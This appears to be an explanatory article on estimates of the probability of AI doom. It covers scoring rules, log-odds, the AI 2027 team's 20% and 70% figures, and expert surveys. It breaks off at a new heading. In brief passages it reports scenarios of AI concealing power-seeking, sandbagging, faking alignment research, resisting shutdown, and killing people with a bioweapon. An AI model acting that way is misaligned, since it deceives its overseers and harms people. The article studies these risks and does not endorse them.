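# Disagreement over the probability of AI doom, and what a team's lowest estimate is worth

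## What a probability of AI doom is and how forecasts are judged

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. AI researchers, company heads and journalists share such estimates in interviews and online, and the figures range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Colleagues also disagree. In April 2025 a small team published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The team's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 70%, while the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gave about 20% and called that the lowest figure on the team.

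The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" had little to do with AI. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler asked on LessWrong, a forum devoted to careful reasoning, why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that scaring people was good marketing. The term remained a dark in-joke among forum members and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public. In September 2026 a researcher resigned in protest from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that AI might well kill everyone. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a rise in questions about p(doom) after the warning, and two weeks later the columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in the Financial Times.

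A probability of AI doom is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes the claim that AI will cause doom, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is not a frequency like those casinos rely on, because nobody can observe a thousand Earths and count how many end in doom. It can still be compared to a lottery, since someone who puts doom at 20% finds it exactly as believable as randomly drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, suggests that people first practise using such numbers for small matters, as in "60% I'll go to the party tonight".

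The theory requires only that degrees of belief be consistent with one another, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. That rules out giving extinction by 2050 a higher chance than extinction by 2100. It also rules out rating a war within three years as less likely than a war in one particular year of the three, an error that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want forecasters to train against. But a person can be consistent at either 1% or 90%, so choosing between the two estimates requires knowing exactly what each person is predicting and then comparing the predictions with events.

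### What an estimate has to name

A usable estimate specifies an event, a deadline and the conditions it assumes. "My p(doom) is 20%" specifies none of them. King lists some of the things a speaker might mean: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever human minds can do), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, which would far outperform us. Someone who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI could give a tiny probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, but a large probability that it would kill us shortly after AGI if someone did build it.

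A commenter under King's essay imagined two people who agree about the future but think they disagree because they define doom differently. Alice says 90% because she counts humanity's permanent loss of control as doom, while Bob says 5% because he means mass death. Both think loss of control is very likely and mass death is unlikely.

"Doom" covers at least three events. Extinction is the easiest to define. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030, 2050 or 2100, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. The tournament's second event, catastrophe, meant the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death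 each killed about a fifth of humanity but would not qualify, because the deaths took decades.

Disempowerment, the third, means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it with extinction as an existential risk, since humanity could recover from neither. It is also the hardest to turn into a question with a clear answer. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that he and his colleagues struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia". One definition the institute used for permanent collapse relies on measurable quantities, such as a world population that stays below one million for a million years, but no one will ever check a forecast over that period.

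CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His forecast has an event and a deadline, but he did not say whether the figure assumed that companies keep racing or that governments step in.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a well-specified question in a survey it ran in May and June 2026 and reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Respondents estimated the probability that, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills, within a five-year period, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. They answered once assuming slow AI progress by 2030, which leaves AI a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert's estimate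 for 2100 was 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. Respondents still had to guess what governments would do, and some wrote that they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed that many people.

Speakers most often leave out the condition of what people do about the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, dislikes the term "p(doom)" partly for this reason. In a thread that another LessWrong member reposted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he asked for "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay added that an unconditional figure encourages fatalism by making doom seem like a constant of physics.

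Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of a worldwide pause in AI development, a 2% chance of extinction if the pause happens, and a 25% chance if it does not. Her overall probability of extinction is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 18%. She can truthfully answer "18%" or "25%" depending on whether the questioner has ruled out a pause, so a listener will not know which probability she gave unless he asks.

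### Calibration and the Brier score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much to make forecasting measurable, began with a complaint about pundits. According to Harford, many were so vague that no one could hold them to account. A pundit who says a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" has defined neither "crisis" nor "soon". Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited for the outcome.

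Once enough deadlines have passed, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happened. She is well calibrated if about 20% of the events she put at 20% happened, about 70% of those she put at 70%, and so on. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a city where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning has excellent calibration, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

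The Brier score catches this. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Saying 20% costs (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it rains and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it stays dry. Over many days in that city the constant 20% averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A constant 70% averages 0.41. Someone who says 90% on the days that turn out wet and 5% on the dry ones averages 0.004, and has earned it. (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use a version that doubles every figure, so that the worst possible score is 2.)

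The rule also gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe, which is why forecasting researchers trust it. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

The Brier score does a poor job of distinguishing between forecasts of very rare events. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the second person thought the event a hundred times less likely. For work on extinction, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore recommend a logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever occurred. A perfect score is zero, and the two people here get about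 −4.6 and −9.2. Anyone who said the event was impossible gets minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset.

### Log-odds

The same applies to distances between estimates. On the ordinary scale, 20% and 70% are 50 percentage points apart, while 0.4% and 5% are less than five apart. Log-odds measure the gap differently. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(p / (1 − p)).

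| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −5.52 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | +0.85 |

On this scale, people at 0.4% and 5% are about 2.6 units apart, slightly more than people at 20% and 70%, who are about 2.2 apart. The scale suits disagreements because evidence multiplies odds. If a discovery is four times as likely in a world headed for disaster as in a safe one, it multiplies everyone's odds of disaster by four. Someone at 20% moves to 50%, someone at 5% to about 17%, and someone at 0.4% to about 1.6%. The changes in percentage points differ widely, but each person has moved 1.39 units.

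None of this makes a rough estimate more precise. Yudkowsky called most people's figures "pretty rough log-odds" and doubted that many of the people who give them have the basic calibration training needed to mean anything definite by them.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Superforecasters are one of two groups with a claim to special attention on such questions, and their claim rests on past accuracy. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The volunteers gave probabilities for questions about elections, conflicts and economies, most of which resolved within about a year. The project gave the title "superforecaster" to about the most accurate 2%. Superforecasters are generalists who may know little about a subject when they first get a question on it.

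A domain expert is someone who works on the subject, here AI or the dangers it may pose. Experts qualify by their knowledge, and most have never had their predictions scored. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the two groups generalists and specialists in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 people from both groups, about thirty of them experts on AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it credited each group with a distinctive claim to knowledge about the future. The organisers hoped that combining one side's knowledge with the other's skill would produce better forecasts than either could make alone. Neither claim fully covers AI doom. Hadshar notes that superforecasters built their record mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and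 economics, and that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. The experts know the technical subject, but understanding how a system works is a different skill from estimating the probability of its effects on the world.

### Why no one can score an extinction forecast

Waiting to see which group is right does not work for forecasts of extinction. Tetlock's method is to give a forecast a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is that everybody dies.

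Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. If it happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If people survive to 2100, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second gets 0.04, the same score a good weather forecaster gets for giving a 20% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. Because survival was 99% likely on the first view and 80% likely on the second, an observer who had trusted the two equally would now favour the first by about 55 to 45. To favour the first by 20 to 1, the observer would have to see about fourteen separate Earths all survive the same century. A forecast of 70% would lose more credibility, since it made survival only 30% likely, but one survival would not refute it either.

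Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, and in that case the lowest forecast always gets the best score, with 0% scoring perfectly. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but a forecaster who cares only about her reputation among the people still alive in 2100 should give the lowest number she can plausibly defend. Forecasts of catastrophe avoid this problem, because a catastrophe as the tournament defines it could leave most of humanity alive to check them. But there is still only one outcome, perhaps decades away, and it would provide little evidence about whether 2% or 10% was the better forecast.

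Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. One is to ask about smaller events that resolve sooner. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters can build up a record on such questions, but using that record to judge their forecasts of extinction assumes that their skill carries over. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance, while the ones that matter most take decades to resolve.

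Their other idea, reciprocal scoring, does not need the outcome. The organisers split skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Feedback then comes within days, even for a question about 2100. If the teams cannot collude and each expects the other to work carefully, the best strategy is again to look for the true answer, because the other team is likely to reach it too. The 2022 tournament used this method to reward every forecast for dates after 2030. Good reciprocal scores are associated with accuracy on short-range questions, but there is not yet enough evidence that this holds over decades. If both teams share a mistake, the method will reward them for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the whole exercise, and titled their essay on it *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

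## The lowest estimate on the AI 2027 team

Nobody can yet tell whether Alexander's 20% or Kokotajlo's 70% is more accurate, but the two men explained their figures one after the other in the same interview. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them for *2027 Intelligence Explosion* on 3 April 2025, the day *AI 2027* came out. The scenario follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and soon outdo the best people at every mental task. Partway through, the company finds inconclusive signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the story splits. In one ending, the company patches over the signs and keeps racing China. By 2030 the AIs run nearly everything, and they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company returns to an older, more controllable model, and humanity survives.

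Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, supplied the overall vision. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the scenario full time with him, and Romeo Dean worked part time on the computing and security forecasts. Alexander joined to help with the writing. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that Alexander spent "substantially less time" on it than any of the others, including Dean. He also thought Alexander's rewrites of several drafts contributed a great deal to the project's success.

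### The two answers

While discussing the race with China, Kokotajlo volunteered to Patel that his p(doom) was "sort of infamously high, like 70%", partly because so many things have to go right. If the US slows down on its own, China takes the lead, which he called a terrible future. If the US races as fast as it can, it loses control of its AIs. So it has to do enough alignment research (work on making AIs pursue the goals their makers intend) to keep control, but not so much that China wins. The few people in charge also have to agree to share power and then spread it more widely, with the legislature involved. Otherwise the result is a "horrifying dictatorship or oligarchy".

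Someone who is fairly hopeful about each step can still arrive at a high probability of doom by this kind of reasoning. Suppose the world has to clear three hurdles (not ceding the lead, keeping control of the AIs, and sharing power) and has a two-in-three chance at each. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all of them is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, which leaves about 70% for doom. Kokotajlo gave no such breakdown.

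Alexander described himself as the project's writer and "celebrity spokesperson", and as the only person on the team who was "not a genius forecaster". He said that, maybe for a related reason, his p(doom) was the lowest on the team, "more like 20%".

First, Alexander thought AIs might turn out aligned by default. Companies reward AIs for succeeding at tasks, which encourages them to seek power, but also train them not to seek it in particular ways. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI learns to seek power and hide that it is doing so. Alexander thought a real AI might instead learn both lessons in the right combination. He knew many people consider this very unlikely, but he had not yet had the discussion that made their view stick.

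Alexander also expected a race between alignment work and loss of control. Companies will ask their AIs to solve alignment, and even misaligned AIs will want a solution so that their successors share their goals. People might get that solution before they lose control, or it might come too late, when the AIs can withhold it or hand over a fake. One hope is mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Alexander had no idea whether the solution or the loss of control would come first. He called himself agnostic on all of it, and said that this left a big chunk of probability in which humanity does okay.

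His agnosticism gives him a low number because his two reasons describe separate ways to avoid disaster, and disaster happens only if both fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other, the probability of disaster is 25%. Alexander made the same point in 2026, writing that he could think of many stories in which humans win and that misalignment would have to survive all of them. One crux of the two men's disagreement is whether survival requires several things to go right or disaster requires several things to go wrong.

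Neither calculation is robust, because the steps are not independent. If alignment is a very hard problem, AIs are less likely to come out aligned by default and also less likely to solve it in time. If Alexander's two escapes always failed together, his 25% would rise to 50%. If Kokotajlo's three hurdles were always either all cleared or all failed, his 70% would drop to 33%. Alexander's total would then be higher than Kokotajlo's, even though neither had changed his estimate for any step.

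Alexander gave a fuller case in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He asked readers to consider the dumbest AI that can solve the alignment problem. It may not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies for what would feel to the copies like centuries. If it arrives before any AI that could defeat humanity, it can solve the problem for us.

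He also warned that alignment has a philosophical side with little clear-cut training data, so AIs might get good at automating the economy, or at destroying humanity, well before they get good at alignment. A misaligned AI might also sandbag by deliberately doing bad work while appearing to try. He argued that such an AI would still need real alignment research for its own successor. It would therefore have to do the work properly and show people faked results, and lie detectors or rival AIs might catch it.

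He also found today's language models surprisingly friendly. He had told Patel the year before that they were a great improvement on the game-playing agents that alignment researchers once expected, though he worried that companies were now moving back towards such agents. Kokotajlo agreed that the shift to language models had been fortunate, so it does little to explain why their estimates are fifty points apart.

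### What the 20% leaves out

Alexander told Patel that his figure was "literally just p(doom) and not p(doom or oligarchy)", and that the 80% of cases in which people survive include many very bad ones. Kokotajlo had just named dictatorship and oligarchy among the outcomes to avoid. If his 70% includes them, he gave his higher number in answer to a broader question than Alexander's. Kokotajlo did not say how much of the 70% was oligarchy.

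The 2026 post lets readers work out a broader figure for Alexander. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given how seriously companies now pursue safety, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. He would put it at 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

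If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned and have purposes of their own, or they might serve a regime with abhorrent values. A nuclear war or bioweapon attack might also occur on the way to superintelligence.

Alexander's estimate for elimination or permanent curtailment, a definition nearer to Kokotajlo's, is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. In log-odds, 20% and 70% are 2.2 units apart, while 44% and 70% are 1.1 apart. If Kokotajlo's 70% uses this broader definition, about half of the gap between their estimates comes from the difference in definitions.

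The 44% figure depends on how one reads "additional". The "if" in his sentence suggests he meant 30% of the remaining cases, which gives 44%, but he could have meant 30 percentage points on top of the 20%, which gives 50%.

An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity also might not do it. Humans could not stop it after the point of no return, but other AIs might, or it might settle for something less than killing everyone. Suppose only half of the AIs that wanted to eliminate humanity did so, and the 30% applied to all the remaining cases. The total would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, so this doubt affects the 20% more than the broader figure.

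The 30% also includes some extinction risk, because the bioweapon Alexander mentions there is "omnicidal". His estimate of the chance of human extinction from all the causes he lists could therefore be somewhat above 20%, even if every AI that wanted to eliminate humanity succeeded.

Neither of Alexander's estimates is tied to a date. The 2026 estimate depends on a milestone that he thinks has a 25% chance of coming more than fifty years after AGI. He also rounds to 20% whether or not he allows for a possible pause in AI development, so a difference of two or three points between his number and someone else's isn't meaningful.

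### The other members' numbers

Alexander's remark is the main evidence that everyone else on the team was above 20%, because few of the others have given a comparable figure. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a June 2025 copy of an online encyclopedia's table, lists Lifland at about 35–40%. That figure comes from Ozzie Gooen's February 2023 interview, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, two years before the scenario came out. The encyclopedia has since dropped the entry.

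Lifland's more recent statement, to AXRP in August 2026, concerns a narrower event. Asked whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone, he put the probability below 50% and said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He argued that such an AI could keep people alive by moving everyone to Antarctica and would lose only a little industrial growth, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough to save them.

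Someone who puts an AI takeover at 70%, with even odds that the AI then kills everyone, puts extinction from a takeover at 35%. That is much closer to Alexander's 20% than the headline 70% is. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo would accept that split, because Lifland did not say which authors were near 50%.

There is no figure for Larsen, but The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI* describes him as pessimistic that people will handle the risks in time. An unsigned reply from the AI 2027 team in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread said that a takeover was probable, but that the writer was "only maybe 70% confident" of that. Kokotajlo may well have written the reply, so it should not count as a 70% from a second team member.

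| Person and date | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Doom, apparently including dictatorship or oligarchy | about 70% |
| Alexander, 2025 | Doom, excluding oligarchy | about 20% |
| Alexander, 2026 | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 20% |
| Alexander, 2026, combined | Elimination or permanently curtailed potential | 44% (or 50%) |
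| Lifland, 2023 | P(doom), undefined | 35–40% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Everyone dies, given a misaligned AI in control | below 50% |

Secondary accounts get even Kokotajlo's well-known figure wrong. An April 2026 forum post advertising a search tool for podcast transcripts said that Alexander and Kokotajlo both landed around 20%. In the transcript, Kokotajlo's 70% comes just before Alexander's 20%. PrivacyTools gives Kokotajlo's figure as 70–80% and cites the Patel interview, where he said only "like 70%". Alexander also gave a 20% probability earlier in the conversation, to events moving as fast as the scenario describes, and a reader who searches the transcript for the number could easily mistake it for his p(doom).

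### What "least extreme" can mean

The phrase "least extreme member of the team" has three possible meanings that don't always describe the same person, so it may fit Alexander in one sense but not another.

If the label means the lowest estimate on the team, it fits Alexander by his own account, but it depends as much on his colleagues' estimates as on his own. Someone at 20% would be the highest on a team of sceptics. The label also describes the team as it was in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, now lists a core team of seven that doesn't include Alexander.

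"Least extreme" can also mean closest to outside opinion, in which case it matters which outsiders are used for comparison. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Alexander's estimate is for a different event, but as a rough guide, his 20% is about 0.8 units of log-odds from the survey median and Kokotajlo's 70% is about 3.0. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he was more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety at all, and more pessimistic than the average member of the public.

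The remaining meaning is closest to even odds, and by that measure Alexander's 20% no longer qualifies. Its log-odds are −1.39, against +0.85 for Kokotajlo's 70%. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence of 4 to 1 to get down to 20% but only 7 to 3 to get up to 70%, so Alexander's claim is the more confident one. That is a little odd given that he calls himself agnostic, unless he is agnostic about several separate ways of being saved. Lifland's old figure, between −0.62 and −0.41, is closer to even odds than either, but Alexander's combined figure of 44%, at −0.24, is closer still. Alexander is therefore either the most extreme of the three or the least, depending on whether dictatorship counts as doom.

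Alexander's estimate was the lowest on the team, which is usually what people have in mind when they ask what it adds to the team's forecast. Having the lowest estimate does not show that he was moderate or cautious.

### Two conclusions his remark invites

Alexander mentioned his forecasting ability and his low number in the same breath, which suggests an argument for discounting him:

1. Alexander has a weaker forecasting record than his teammates.
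2. People with better records give more accurate probabilities, even for an unprecedented event such as AI doom.
3. When one weaker forecaster disagrees with several stronger ones, he is probably the one who is wrong.
4. So his 20% is probably too low, and the team should give it little weight.

The claim about forecasting records is partly true. Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, which Alexander called the world's top forecasting team, and Alexander said Lifland had won the top forecasting competition. Alexander told Patel that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was almost exactly right, though Kokotajlo himself said he got a bunch right and a bunch wrong. For Larsen and another colleague, Jonas Vollmer, Alexander cited great work in AI, which is not a forecasting record.

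The argument depends most on the second premise, but nobody has shown that skill at forecasting questions that resolve within a year extends to forecasting doom. The third premise holds only if the teammates reached their estimates separately, but the three full-time members had worked together for about nine months. Alexander said only that his record and his estimate were "maybe related".

In 2026 he gave a different reason to discount him. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he was optimistic about alignment probably because "I don't understand these techniques well enough" to see their flaws.

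His position on the team also suggests an argument for moving towards him:

1. People who spend a year writing about an AI catastrophe mostly thought one likely before they began, and working together strengthens that belief.
2. Both effects push their estimates above what the evidence supports.
3. Alexander was less exposed to them.
4. So his lower figure is probably nearer the truth, and the team should move towards it.

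Lifland gave some support to the idea that the team already believed in the danger. He told AXRP that misalignment was the team's median view going in and that it is hard to change one's view, though he thought they had tried to stay open. This does not show that their shared view is a distortion, since people may take up a subject because good evidence has convinced them.

Alexander was less immersed in the project, but he was hardly an outsider. He had been thinking about AI for over a decade. He called many of the team "kind of my heroes" and said he learned a huge amount from them. By 2026 he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project on when powerful AI would arrive, though he preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones.

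His 20% also predates his work with them. In July 2023, on Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of AI extinction at 33%. After reading the much lower forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, he lowered his estimate to "20 - 25%", the lowest figure he could bring himself to believe. The number he later brought to the team therefore already partly reflected those forecasts, and averaging it with the tournament's results would count the same forecasters twice.

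## How far apart the estimates are and whether they answer the same question

The forecasts that lowered Alexander's estimate in 2023 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, many with short deadlines so that the institute can later compare people's accuracy about 2024 and 2030 with their accuracy about 2050.

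Participants began with their own forecasts and revised them in teams over four stages, writing down their reasons. The institute offered prizes for good arguments as well as good forecasts, and used reciprocal scoring for the distant dates. These were the first public forecasts of AI extinction from superforecasters who had a financial incentive. The quality of the forecasts still varied. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Another complained of people who rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, and of one who expected that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

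The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war.

Participants disagreed much more than those medians show. Seven put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

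### Surveys since the tournament

In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues replied to a much larger survey. Different respondents received different versions of the extinction question. One version, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

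Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reprints the results of another survey, from December 2024. A quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The median was 10%.

The highest estimates come from people who work on the danger full time. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more, so Kokotajlo's figure would have been high but not unusual in that group.

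The organisers did not mention AI in the question, so the 25% covers all causes, even if AI makes up most of it. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the risk to come from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Besides its slow and rapid cases, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe without specifying how fast AI would progress. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article.

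The newest forecasts come from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, a public dashboard on which four leading models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. On 10 September 2026 the median of their forecasts was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the human experts' figures. The individual forecasts for 2050 included 1.5% from Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5% from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Less than two weeks later, Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) gave the dashboard's 2050 figure as under 5%. The institute updates the dashboard regularly, so the forecast may have changed.

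| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% die within five years) | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | none | 5% |
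| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP superforecasters, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.4% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models (AIRO), September 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12.3% |

### Means, medians and distances

The 2023 survey's mean is more than three times its median, and people cite both as what AI researchers think. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%. The median, or middle answer, is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the survey. The 53% answer accounts for nearly two thirds of that mean.

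Disagreement at the low end barely affects the mean. If the two lowest answers dropped from 1% and 2% to one in a million, the mean would fall only from 16.2% to 15.6%, and the median would stay at 5%. Averaging the five original answers as log-odds, which treats high and low answers alike, gives about 7%.

Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the purpose. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should bet according to the mean. The median describes the typical respondent and is barely changed by a few careless or extreme answers, which matters here because one forecaster expects fewer than 100 more humans to be born.

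The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of average. The tournament's extinction medians, 0.38% and 3%, are under three percentage points apart, but the gap in log-odds is 2.1, almost as large as the gap between Alexander's 20% and Kokotajlo's 70%. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median of 0.02% was 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%, though the two differ by only about 0.02 percentage points.

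Hanania reprints a 2022 chart of experts' extinction estimates, which range from 0.1% to 100%. The estimates are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many experts fall between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. On an ordinary scale, most of the estimates would cluster near zero and the rest would be spread thinly up to 100%.

### Which event

The tournament experts' median probability was four times as high for a catastrophe as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times as high. In log-odds, these differences are 1.5 and 1.7 units.

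Their written reasons explain why they gave extinction a much lower estimate. To kill nearly everyone, an AI would have to find people on small islands and in remote jungle. One team pointed out that the uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for survival. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them. This argument is about whether an AI would kill nearly everyone, so someone who accepts it can still think humans are likely to lose control.

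The tournament had no question on permanent disempowerment, which many people with a high p(doom) fear most. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has guessed that if AIs take over, about half the people alive will die and there is about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, who mostly agrees, puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction. Someone who held both views could therefore answer 35% if asked about takeover and 9% if asked about extinction, a difference of 1.7 units.

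Even when a question uses the word "disempowerment", people differ on what they count. One of the safety leaders excluded any future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind exist. Another gave extinction less than a 10% chance and permanent disempowerment a significant chance, but added that disempowerment may not make the future bad.

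Estimates also depend on what respondents count as caused by AI. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert who assumed rapid progress gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some respondents attributed most of the danger to AI because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others counted pandemics and nuclear war as separate dangers. Two people who expect the same war may therefore give different estimates of AI risk, depending on how much they blame AI for the war.

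"Catastrophe" can mean something far milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts gave every one of them more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if people take practical steps to reduce it, and gave five of them, including environmental harm and unemployment, more than 10%. These figures are all more than double the tournament's 2.13%, but the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a LessWrong summary of the study.

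A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. The LEAP panel considered a much smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put its probability at 70%, above the median expert's 62%. The $100 billion threshold is fairly low, since the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in losses to cybercrime in 2031 alone if AI progresses rapidly.

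### By when

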